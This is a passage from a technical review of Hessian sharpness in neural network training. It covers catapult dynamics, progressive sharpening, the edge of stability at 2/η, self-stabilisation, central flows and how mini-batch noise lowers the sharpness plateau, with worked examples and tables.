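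When the width was at least eight times the depth, the largest usable learning rate was inversely proportional to depth × width raised to a power between 0.69 and 0.76, so doubling depth × width cut it by about 40%. Iyer and colleagues had to train the input layer at a hundredth of the main rate to get such a clean relationship. In the networks for which they compared the two directly, the largest usable rate was always above 2/λmax. These results are consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit on λmax, but they contradict the idea that the initial sharpness caps the learning rate. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the cap rises almost at once, because the sharpness of Kaiming-initialised networks drops steeply as soon as training starts.

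### A catapult with two weights

A step size too large for the initial curvature can itself cause such a drop, an effect Lewkowycz and colleagues call the catapult. The loss rises for a few steps while the curvature falls, and training then converges in a flatter region.

Two weights are enough to produce one. Let the output be uv, the target 0 and the loss ½(uv)², which is the model above with n = 1. Gradient descent with learning rate η gives

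u → u(1 − ηv²)  and  v → v(1 − ηu²)

Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is u². Start at u = 2 and v = 0.1, where the sharpness is 4.04 and the stability limit on the learning rate is therefore about 0.495. With a learning rate of 0.6, training goes as follows:

| Step | u | v | Loss | λmax | λmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 4.04 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.19 | 0.071 | 4.00 | −0.11 |
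| 4 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 0.161 | 3.76 | −0.26 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.094 | 2.94 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 2.40 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2.36 | −0.001 |

At first, each step multiplies v by about −1.4, so v alternates in sign and grows in magnitude, and the loss rises eightfold in four steps. Each step also shrinks u slightly, and by more as v grows. Once u² falls below 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33, the oscillation in v dies out. Training ends at a minimum with a sharpness of about 2.36. With a learning rate of 0.4, the loss falls at every step and the final sharpness is about 3.95.

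For any width n, Lewkowycz and colleagues derive exact equations for the output f and the Gauss–Newton eigenvalue λ:

f → f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In a wide network f²/n is tiny at first, so λ barely changes. If η is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of λ, the output shrinks to zero and λ stays almost constant. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows until it is of order √n, which takes a number of steps proportional to log n. λ then starts to fall appreciably, and the output shrinks again once λ is below 2/η. If η is above 4/λ₀, λ rises and training diverges.

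Real networks behaved similarly in their experiments, which all used wide networks and squared error. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix, which is close to λmax in wide networks. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, this eigenvalue stayed constant for learning rates η below 2/λ₀ and dropped below 2/η for larger ones. The rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The main difference was that ReLU networks diverged at a learning rate near 12/λ₀, not 4/λ₀.

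The evidence for classification losses is less complete. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult in linear networks with logistic and exponential losses, but the catapult depends on whether the classes can be separated.

### How learning rate, width and depth change the early fall

Very wide networks have a sharp threshold at 2/λmax, but narrower and deeper ones do not. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, measured sharpness during the first steps of SGD, writing the learning rate as c divided by the initial sharpness. On a quadratic, the loss can start to rise at c = 2. They looked for the values of c at which the loss first rises above its initial value, at which the sharpness does so too, and at which training diverges. Two convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared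 error and batches of 512, gave very different answers:

| Network | Loss first rises | Sharpness first rises | Largest c without divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, width 512 | 2.82 | 5.65 | 17.14 |
| 10 layers, width 128 | 36.75 | 39.39 | 48.50 |

In the deeper, narrower network, the loss did not rise at all until the step size reached 18 times the quadratic limit. Over most of this range, the loss and the sharpness fell together from the start, so sharpness can also drop early without a catapult.

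The term η²f²/n in the equation for f may explain this. If λ = 2, f = 1 and η = 1.25, then ηλ = 2.5. With n = 512 hidden units, one step multiplies the output by about −1.5, and the loss more than doubles. With n = 2, the term is about 0.78, so the step multiplies the output by about −0.72. The loss nearly halves, and λ falls from 2 to about 1.06.

The extra term vanishes if the initial output is zero, so Kalra and Barkeshli tested the explanation by setting that output to zero. They either subtracted the initial output from the network's output throughout training or started the last layer's weights at zero. The threshold for a rising loss then no longer depended on width or depth. They also rescaled the network's output, and found that sharpness fell early in training when the initial outputs were large relative to the labels and rose when they were small. Whether sharpness falls early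 therefore depends on how far the random network's outputs overshoot their targets.

The sharpness can also fall when the step size is stable. Iyer and colleagues trained a Kaiming-initialised network by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with η = 2/110. The initial sharpness was well below the stability limit of 2/η = 110, but it still fell.

Kalra and Barkeshli tested whether a catapult carries training over a barrier into another valley by measuring the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after ten steps. In the wider network, the loss during training rose above its starting value once c reached 2.82, but the loss along the straight line did not until c reached 5.65. Between those values, training passed through higher loss to reach weights that the straight path would have reached without such a rise. In the deeper network, they found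 no barrier along the line at any learning rate.

With cross-entropy, the results were similar but noisier, except that in wide networks the loss first rose at a c of about 4 instead of 2. All these findings apply to plain SGD in networks that are not too deep for their width. In fully connected networks, random fluctuations obscured the pattern once depth exceeded about a sixteenth of the width.

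### What the initial eigenvalues predict

The initial λmax, λ₀, gives a useful scale for choosing a learning rate, but the largest workable rate is not a fixed multiple of 1/λ₀. In the experiments above, it ranged from about 12/λ₀ to 48.5/λ₀.

The sharpness at initialisation is a poor guide to the sharpness later in training. Under full-batch gradient descent, Iyer and colleagues compared LeCun initialisation, which starts with low sharpness, with Kaiming initialisation, which starts with much higher sharpness. At the same learning rates η, the sharpness in both cases eventually hovered near 2/η or slightly above it.

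The learning rate affects how much of the initial sharpness remains after the first few hundred steps. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the sharpness of seven-layer convolutional networks at step 200/c, where c is the learning rate multiplied by the sharpness at initialisation. For c below 2, the sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate. Between 2 and 8 it dropped steeply as c increased, and above 8 it stayed low.

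They chose that moment because the sharpness had mostly stopped changing by then. It stayed roughly constant for a while before progressive sharpening, the slow rise that often follows in stable training. Most of the training was still to come, so this early plateau shows that a steady λmax need not mean convergence. The plateau is short compared with the later phases, so a test could rule it out by requiring λmax to stay steady for long enough. In very wide networks, though, the theory of Lewkowycz and colleagues predicts that the largest kernel eigenvalue hardly changes during training at learning rates below 2/λ₀, so requiring a longer steady period would not help.

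The initial λmin is even less useful for predicting where training will end. In the two-weight example, it falls from −0.03 to below −0.25 and returns almost to zero within ten steps, because it follows the size of the error.

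## The largest eigenvalue under full-batch gradient descent

After the first steps, the sharpness of a network trained by full-batch gradient descent usually climbs until it reaches 2/η, the limit of stability on a quadratic loss. It then stays close to that value while the loss keeps falling. Cohen and colleagues, who documented this pattern in many networks, call the climb progressive sharpening and the regime that follows the edge of stability. Later work explains fairly well why the sharpness stops near 2/η, but it is less clear why it climbs.

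### From the first rise to the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues' main network had two hidden layers of 200 units with tanh activation. They trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until it classified 99% of them correctly. With squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start, but never reached the stability limit of 600. With cross-entropy, it also rose for most of the run but dropped near the end, because the curvature of that loss shrinks as the network becomes confident.

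They then trained the same network with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic whose curvature is too high for the step size. For about 200 steps the jumps were too small to affect the loss much. At around step 215 the loss spiked. It then came down and kept falling over the following hundreds of steps, with further rises along the way, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing.

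Cohen and colleagues tested the quadratic picture by replacing the real loss in mid-run with its quadratic approximation around the current weights, then continuing gradient descent on that. The two loss curves almost coincided when they switched before the sharpness had reached 2/η, but when they switched afterwards, the loss on the quadratic grew rapidly while the real loss kept falling overall, though unevenly. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so whatever keeps real training from diverging must depend on how the curvature changes as the weights move.

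### The learning rate sets the height of the plateau

For the same network, images and loss, the optimiser's learning rate determines where the sharpness levels off. The plateau is near 2/0.01 = 200 at η = 0.01 and near 300 at η = 2/300, or about 0.0067.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this within a single run. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. The plateau at 200 was therefore not evidence that training had finished or that there were no sharper regions nearby.

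Momentum changes the limit. With ordinary momentum β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η. With Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at the point where momentum alone would carry the weights, it is (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)). In both cases, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness rise to the limit and then level off or oscillate around it.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Predicted plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 200 |
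| Gradient descent | 0.0067 | 300 |
| Ordinary momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | about 136 |

Before the plateau, the learning rate matters much less. Cohen and colleagues plotted the sharpness against the number of steps multiplied by η, which measures how far training has progressed regardless of step size. The curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own 2/η. Up to that point, every run was following the gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would trace with infinitely small steps. Runs with larger learning rates leave this path sooner. If η is below 2 divided by the peak sharpness along the gradient flow, training never reaches the edge of stability. A deep linear network and a transformer did not follow the gradient flow this closely, although their sharpness still ended up near 2/η.

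Other eigenvalues behave much like the largest. In the main network, Cohen and colleagues tracked the top six at four learning rates for each loss. Under squared error, all six rose past 2/η and levelled off just above it. Under cross-entropy, all six also rose and levelled off, but some of the smaller ones levelled off below 2/η. The eigenvalues level off at different times, so the sharpness can be flat while the second or third eigenvalue is still rising.

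### Larger networks and exceptions

Cohen and colleagues reproduced the pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with both losses. They also found it in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in networks fitted to synthetic data.

On all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the sharpening was far stronger. The Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to trace a continuous path accurately, was used to follow the gradient flow and find how high the sharpness would go without instability. In a VGG network with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using batch statistics, the sharpness rose from 6.4 to a peak of 2,228. Stable gradient descent would therefore need a learning rate below about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, for which 2/η is only 12.5, the same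 network finished training in 329 steps.

The other two networks sharpened so much that following the gradient flow to the end of training was too slow. The largest eigenvalue rose from 0.64 to 2,462 in a VGG without batch normalisation by the time it reached 37% training accuracy, and from 1.07 to 761 in a ResNet by 43%. For networks like these, any practical learning rate leads to the edge of stability.

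Trying to stay below the edge can slow training. In one test, Cohen and colleagues reset the learning rate at every step to 1/λmax, which guarantees that the loss falls each time. A run with the learning rate fixed at the initial value of 1/λmax soon became unstable but still trained faster, because progressive sharpening kept reducing the learning rate in the other run.

The sharpness does not always settle just above 2/η. In shallow or wide networks, or on small or easy datasets, it may rise so little that it never reaches 2/η at a reasonable learning rate η. In ReLU networks it sometimes levels off slightly below 2/η, possibly because the loss has kinks that a second derivative cannot describe. In networks with batch normalisation trained at a very small learning rate, the sharpness at the weights themselves can also level off below 2/η, but the sharpness measured halfway between one step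 and the next still sits just above it.

### Why the sharpness rises

Cohen and colleagues said in 2021 that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. Cohen, Damian and colleagues still called it "theoretically unexplained" in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). More recent work offers partial answers.

The sharpness rises partly because the output gradients grow. Cohen and colleagues found this growth in the Gauss–Newton term, which dominates the Hessian near the top of the spectrum. Even when the sharpness dropped at the end of training with cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix, which depends only on those gradients, kept rising.

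Output gradients can grow because the weights grow. In the two-weight network of the catapult example, each weight scales the output's gradient with respect to the other, and the Gauss–Newton eigenvalue is the sum of the two squared weights. If both weights start at 0.5 and the target is 4 instead of 0, training has to raise both weights to 2, which increases the eigenvalue from 0.5 to 8.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, prove the general version for two-layer linear networks with squared error. If the inputs have variance one in every direction, the largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of the two weight matrices' largest singular values (the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector). They use this result to explain why sharpness falls early in training, when the weights shrink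 as the outputs come into line with the labels, and rises later, when the weights grow. In two- and four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, the sum of all the Hessian eigenvalues closely followed the squared length of the weight vector. This supports the explanation, but the sum of millions of eigenvalues can move differently from the largest one.

For deeper linear networks they also derive the sharpness at the end of training, assuming that the layers are "balanced", meaning that neighbouring weight matrices have matching singular values and directions. With L layers, input variance v, and a perfect fit to labels coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the largest eigenvalue is

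λmax = L · v^(1/L) · c^(1 − 1/L)

where c is the fraction of the examples that belong to the largest class. For two layers, v = 1 and ten equal classes, this gives 0.63. If one class has half of the examples, it gives 1.41.

The formula does not include the number of training examples, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that larger training sets produced more sharpening. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement and suggest that the shape of the loss or the behaviour of the optimiser explains it. The settings also differ, since the formula gives the sharpness of a linear network that fits its data perfectly, while Cohen and colleagues tracked sharpness during the training of a tanh network with cross-entropy. The results conflict on easy datasets too, because Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening on easy data, but the formula gives a sharper solution for a dataset dominated by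 one class, which is easy to learn.

The theory's weakest assumption is that the inputs have equal variance in every direction. When Singh and colleagues used the original inputs, which violate this assumption, the final sharpness no longer varied consistently with the size of the largest class. The prediction still held when they used a standard random initialisation instead of balanced layers, and it roughly held for a tanh network.

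A model with only three weights makes it possible to prove both the rise and the hovering. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, use inputs with two features. The first, x₁, varies a lot but is irrelevant. The second, x₂, varies little and is the correct answer. They chose this set-up because earlier work had linked oscillations in image classifiers to prominent but uninformative features, such as the background colour of a picture. The network's output is a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). With variances of 100 and 0.01, the loss is

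L = ½ · 100(ab₁)² + ½ · 0.01(ab₂ − 1)²

To fit the answer, ab₂ must reach 1, so gradient descent raises both a and b₂. But a also multiplies the irrelevant feature, and the curvature of the loss along b₁ is 100a². The sharpness stays between 100a² and 12% above it, so it rises because the network is learning the useful feature.

Each step multiplies b₁ by 1 − 100ηa². At η = 0.05, this factor passes −1 when a exceeds about 0.63, which is where 100a² reaches 2/η = 40. From then on b₁ oscillates and grows. The gradient with respect to a is

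100ab₁² − 0.01b₂(1 − ab₂)

so a large enough b₁ reverses the growth of a. With a = 0.63 and b₂ = 1, an oscillation of about 0.008 in b₁ is enough. The sharpness then falls, b₁ shrinks again, and a resumes its rise.

Liu and colleagues prove that the sharpness in this model never exceeds 4.71/η, and that training converges to a perfect fit with a sharpness of at most about 2/η. The proof requires a restricted set of starting weights and a rule that caps the size of b₁. They also point out that an earlier proof for very wide two-layer networks, based on the size of the output layer's weights, assumes an upper limit on the sharpness. Their proof does not, but their model has only three weights and is much simpler than an image classifier.

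In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested whether the optimiser contributes to the rise. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers that differ in how they retain past gradients, over a wide range of learning rates. They also examined a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The batches held 4,096 images, so this was not quite full-batch training.

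Momentum carries each gradient into later updates, so Lee and Lee multiplied each learning rate by the total weight the optimiser gives to one gradient across all updates. With this correction, the sharpness curves of all ten optimisers almost coincided until they approached the edge of stability. The curve's shape differed between the three architectures, and Lee and Lee conclude that progressive sharpening comes from the model and the data.

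They divide the learning rates into a low range where the sharpness ends below its initial value and the network barely learns, a middle range where the sharpness rises, and a high range where it follows the 2/η rule. Every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the runs with the lowest learning rates covered only the beginning of the path. Those runs may therefore have ended after the early fall in sharpness but before the rise. These experiments narrow down the cause without identifying it. They agree with Cohen and colleagues' finding that runs with different learning rates follow the same path until the sharpness reaches 2/η.

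Weight growth is the most concrete explanation so far for why sharpness rises, and it can be proved for small linear networks. No one has shown from a realistic image classifier's architecture and data that its sharpness must rise, or derived how far it will rise. Theories of what happens at the edge of stability mostly assume the rise.

### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training does not diverge once the sharpness passes 2/η. The excess curvature makes the weights oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them towards regions of lower curvature. This push comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

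Let w̄ be a point where the sharpness is 2/η, and let u be the direction of greatest curvature there. If the weights are a distance x away from w̄ along u, the loss is higher than at w̄ by about ½x²λmax, ignoring the slope along u. Moving to a place where λmax is smaller would reduce this extra loss, so the gradient has a component that points towards higher sharpness, and a gradient step moves the opposite way. In full, the gradient is

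∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλmax u + ½x²∇λmax

The first term is the ordinary gradient at w̄. The second makes the weights jump back and forth along u. The third is ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, and comes from the third-order term of the loss. Because x is squared, the third term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its effect builds up while the jumps cancel.

Two quantities are enough to follow what happens next: the displacement x, and the excess sharpness y = λmax − 2/η. Let p = −∇L·∇λmax, which is positive when a step that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness, and let q = ‖∇λmax‖². Under some simplifying assumptions, one step of gradient descent gives

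x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(p − ½qx²)

While |x| is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηp per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y is positive, |x| grows at every step. When |x| exceeds √(2p/q), the third-order push is stronger than the sharpening and y starts to fall. But |x| keeps growing until y is back to zero, so the sharpness drops below 2/η. Then |x| shrinks, the push weakens, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

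For example, let η = 0.01, p = 10 and q = 200,000. The sharpness then rises by 0.1 per step when there is no oscillation, and the balance point for x is 0.01. If x is 0.001 when the sharpness crosses 200, the continuous version of these equations gives the following cycle:

| Point in the cycle | Sharpness | Size of x | Extra loss from the oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness crosses the limit going up | 200 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
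| Sharpness is highest | 206 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness crosses the limit going down | 200 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Sharpness is lowest | 194 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The first stage, from the crossing to the peak, takes about 70 steps. The loss peaks after the sharpness does, when the sharpness has fallen back to 200. With constant p and q, the continuous equations repeat this cycle forever. They have the same form as the predator-prey equations for populations, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as the prey.

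While the weights oscillate in this way, they can still make progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss along this constrained path falls steadily. The actual loss is higher by about x²/η because of the oscillation, so it can rise over a few dozen steps and still fall over thousands.

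They tested a fuller version of the equations on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained with squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a small transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. In these networks the cycles died down after a few rounds, and x settled near √(2p/q) with the sharpness close to 2/η. The theory requires a bound on the fourth derivatives of the loss. This bound failed in some other experiments, especially with logistic loss, so they used a more general form of the equations there.

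The explanation assumes that progressive sharpening continues along the constrained path, which Damian and colleagues do not derive. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the limit, although in practice several usually get there. The proof covers only a limited number of steps and requires the weights to stay near a suitable set of stable points. Liu and colleagues note that in some networks with one unit per layer, this set breaks up into separate pieces, so the constrained path cannot run smoothly to a loss of zero.

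### Central flows

With several eigenvalues at the limit, the oscillations affect one another and become chaotic, so predicting each jump is close to hopeless. Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting only the average position of the weights over many jumps. Averaged over time, x is zero, so the term that causes the jumping disappears. The average of x², written σ², is not zero, and the push towards lower sharpness remains. The averaged path, which they call the central flow, obeys

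dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇λmax)

The size of the oscillation still has to come from somewhere. They obtain it from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. If σ² were smaller than a certain value, the sharpness would rise above the limit, and if it were larger, the sharpness would fall below. The only value that holds it steady is

σ² = 2(−∇L·∇λmax)/‖∇λmax‖²

In the notation above, this is 2p/q, the square of the displacement at which Damian and colleagues' equations balance. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix describing the oscillations in all the relevant directions replaces σ². When none are, the central flow is the same as the gradient flow.

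One test used a vision transformer trained with squared error on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights, while the gradient flow moved further and further from them. The central flow also predicted the average squared size of the oscillations without being fitted to the run. Just after the sharpness reached 200, the central flow was briefly less accurate than the gradient flow, because it starts to restrain the sharpness immediately, while real gradient descent does so only once its oscillations have grown.

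Similar comparisons on other architectures show that the central flow matches the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent. The flow is less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy. Its derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from these comparisons. The flow does not need the condition that fails in networks with one unit per layer, and it handles eigenvalues that reach or leave the limit. But it assumes the plateau at 2/η, so it cannot explain why the sharpness settles there.

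The loss along the central flow is also a better measure of progress than the network's raw loss. It never rises, whereas the raw loss includes a fluctuating contribution from the oscillations.

### Average curvature along each step

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives the value 2/η by another route, from an exact account of how much each step changes the loss. Let d be one step of gradient descent. The gradient at the start of the step is −d/η, so the slope contributes −‖d‖²/η to the change in loss. The curvature contributes ½r‖d‖², where r is the curvature in the direction of the step, averaged between the old weights and the new ones with more emphasis on the beginning. Adding the two gives

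change in loss = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

No approximation is involved. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Now add up all the steps of a run, and let E be the sum of their squared lengths. The average of r over the run, with longer steps counting for more, is

average r = 2/η − 2(total fall in loss)/E

The loss cannot go below zero, so its total fall is limited. If E keeps growing, the last term shrinks and the average curvature approaches 2/η. For example, with η = 0.5 and a total fall of 0.5, the average is 3 when E is 1 and 3.99 when E is 100.

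The argument's weak point is that it needs E to keep growing. In the quadratic valley with eigenvalues 20 and 0.1, a learning rate of 0.09 and both weights starting at 1, the squared step lengths add up to only about 9.0 in total. The loss falls by 10.05, so the formula gives an average of 22.2 − 20.1/9.0, or about 20. This is the curvature of the steep direction, and nothing drives it up to 22.2. Litman presents the result as why training is forced towards 2/η from any starting point, but this holds only if the weights keep moving appreciably after the loss has mostly stopped falling.

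Self-stabilisation explains why they would do so. As long as progressive sharpening pushes against the limit, the oscillation settles at a nonzero size x, and each jump across the valley adds about 4x² to E. By the average-curvature argument, the curvature along those jumps must then be close to 2/η. The argument does not explain progressive sharpening. Litman also notes that it does not predict how long training spends near the limit, and that it excludes ReLU networks, whose losses are not smooth enough.

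Litman checked the formula on three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error and a smooth activation function. In a run with η = 0.5, both r and the sharpness levelled off near 4. In four runs with the same initial weights but different learning rates, the average curvature always approached 2/η within 4,000 steps.

The argument also helps explain why the measured sharpness tends to sit slightly above 2/η. The average r describes the curvature along the step, while the sharpness is the greatest curvature in any direction. At some point between the old and new weights, the curvature along the step equals r, so the sharpness at that point is at least r. The two are equal only if the step lies entirely in a direction of greatest curvature, and real steps also move along flatter directions. For example, if 95% of a step's squared length lies along the top eigenvector and the rest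 lies in directions with almost no curvature, the sharpness must be about 210 for the curvature along the step to be 200.

Measurements on a small transformer fit this account. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reports several Hessian eigenvalues between 5% and 14% above 2/η, while the curvature along the step equalled 2/η. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the largest eigenvalue and 2/η was tiny with squared error and larger with cross-entropy. Litman's inequality is consistent with both gaps but does not predict their size.

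The inequality applies at a point between two successive sets of weights, and the sharpness at the weights themselves can differ, as it did in the networks with batch normalisation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues measure eigenvalues at midpoints throughout their work because this makes the plateaus slightly cleaner. A small gap between a published sharpness curve and 2/η can therefore come from the direction of the steps or from where along a step the Hessian was measured.

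## The largest eigenvalue under mini-batches, adaptive optimisers and changing learning rates

Under SGD, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give a lower plateau. Random batches make training unstable at a lower curvature than full batches do, but researchers disagree about which quantity determines the limit. Adam and other adaptive optimisers have a different limit, which applies to a rescaled Hessian. All these limits depend on the learning rate, so changing the learning rate can by itself start or end a plateau.

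Jastrzębski and colleagues observed part of this behaviour before anyone had named the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues credit the group's 2018 work with showing that SGD moves into sharper regions up to a maximum that depends on the learning rate and batch size. Jastrzębski's group later described a "break-even point" at which the sharpening ends. This point came earlier with larger learning rates and smaller batches, but Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) point out in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the group did not work out where it would fall.

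### Why random batches lower the limit

A loss with one weight w and two training examples shows the effect. The examples' losses are w² and 10w², with curvatures 2 and 20. The full loss has the average curvature, 11, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 2/11, or about 0.182. At a rate of 0.15, each full-batch step multiplies w by −0.65, so training converges.

SGD with one example per batch multiplies w by either 0.7 or −2, at random. On average, w² grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step, so training diverges at a learning rate that was safe for the full batch. If the curvature has mean a and variance s² across batches, the average of w² shrinks only when

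η < 2a/(a² + s²)

Here that limit is about 0.109. Larger batches average over more examples, which reduces s² and moves the limit back towards 2/a.

### Slowed sharpening and the noise kernel norm

Mini-batch noise can also slow the rise in sharpness before sharpness reaches any limit. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, analyse a model whose outputs are a quadratic function of the weights with random coefficients. With small batches, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix rises faster at first but levels off sooner. The slowdown is strongest for the largest eigenvalues. The calculation covers only the first steps and assumes that the initial errors are independent of the network's derivatives, so it gives a possible explanation for slow sharpening in real networks but does not describe a whole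 training run.

Agarwala and Pennington also derive a stability limit for SGD with squared error, using the same reasoning as in the two-example loss but with many weights. Their "noise kernel norm", 𝒦, is 0 for full-batch training and 1 when noise alone makes a linearised network unstable. If every kernel eigenvalue is far below 2/η, then

𝒦 ≈ (η/2B) × (sum of the kernel eigenvalues)

where B is the batch size and the kernel matrix is divided by the number of training outputs. For example, with η = 0.01, B = 10 and 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 2, 𝒦 is about 1, although each eigenvalue is a hundredth of the full-batch limit of 200. Many moderate eigenvalues can therefore cause an instability that λmax would not reveal.

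They computed 𝒦 exactly for a fully connected network trained on 2,500 MNIST images. With one image per batch and a moderate learning rate, 𝒦 rose above 1, then fell and settled below it. With large batches, the largest kernel eigenvalue ended at 2/η over a wide range of learning rates. With small batches, it never reached that value, and its final value depended on η/B rather than η alone. In these small-batch runs, the training loss after a fixed number of passes was lowest when 𝒦 ended between about 0.6 and 0.8. The largest eigenvalue predicted that loss poorly, even when multiplied by the learning rate.

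Computing 𝒦 exactly for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would need a matrix with 500,000 rows, so Agarwala and Pennington estimated it from the sum of the kernel eigenvalues. They did not plot λmax. They trained with squared error, momentum of 0.9, a penalty on large weights and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards the end. With batches of 128, the estimate rose steeply, stayed level for much of training and then fell. It remained of order one across initial learning rates that varied by a factor of 100.

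The late fall in 𝒦 came mainly from the learning-rate schedule, because 𝒦 is proportional to the learning rate. The sum of the eigenvalues rose slowly for most of training. The product of curvature and learning rate can therefore stay flat or fall while the curvature rises.

### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano propose a different quantity for SGD. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B. The batch sharpness is

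E[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, and batches with larger gradients count for more.

The threshold of 2/η comes from how a single step changes the loss on its own batch. On a quadratic, the step −ηg_B changes that loss by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_B g_B. Averaged over batches, this change is negative if the batch sharpness is below 2/η and positive if it is above. For the two-example loss, the batch sharpness is 19.8, compared with a full-data curvature of 11, because the sharper example also has the larger gradient.

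Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with various batch sizes and learning rates. After a period of sharpening, the batch sharpness levelled off at about 2/η in each case. The full-data λmax levelled off at a lower value, and the gap was wider for smaller batches. They saw the same pattern in other architectures, on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and on the SVHN house-number photographs.

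A plateau at 2/η does not prove that curvature is limiting training, however. Replace H_B in the numerator with the full-data Hessian H, and replace the denominator with the squared norm of the full gradient:

E[g_BᵀH g_B] / ‖∇L‖²

This ratio is about 2/η whenever SGD fluctuates without changing the average loss, because the decrease in loss from the slope then balances the increase from the noise. Andreyev and Beneventano show this on a quadratic whose curvature is always 1. The ratio stays near 2/η at every stable learning rate they try, even though the curvature never adapts to the learning rate.

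They therefore changed the learning rate or batch size in the middle of training. If the batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, a higher learning rate or smaller batch caused a catapult, in which the loss shot up before training settled again. If the batch sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, the same change did not cause a catapult, even though the other ratio was already at 2/η. This is better evidence for batch sharpness than the plateau alone. Catapults also occurred without any intervention, when SGD happened to draw several unusually sharp batches in a row.

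### How gradient noise creates the gap

In full-batch training, oscillation along the sharpest direction pushes the sharpness down. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, add gradient noise to the equations that Damian and colleagues used to explain this. As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is λmax − 2/η, p measures how strongly ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness, and q is the squared norm of the sharpness gradient. With noise ζ of variance σ² along the sharpest direction, the displacement follows

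x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² must still be 2p/q, as in full-batch training. But the noise now adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step. To stop x² from growing, the factor 1 + ηy must be slightly below 1, so y must be negative. Solving for y gives

2/η − λmax ≈ ηqσ²/(4p)

With the values from the full-batch example (η = 0.01, p = 10 and q = 200,000), a noise variance of 0.2 lowers the plateau from 200 to 190. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance, which lowers the plateau to about 180. If the batch sharpness equals 2/η, this formula also gives the gap between the batch sharpness and λmax.

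Liao and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01 and squared error:

| Network | Full batch | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
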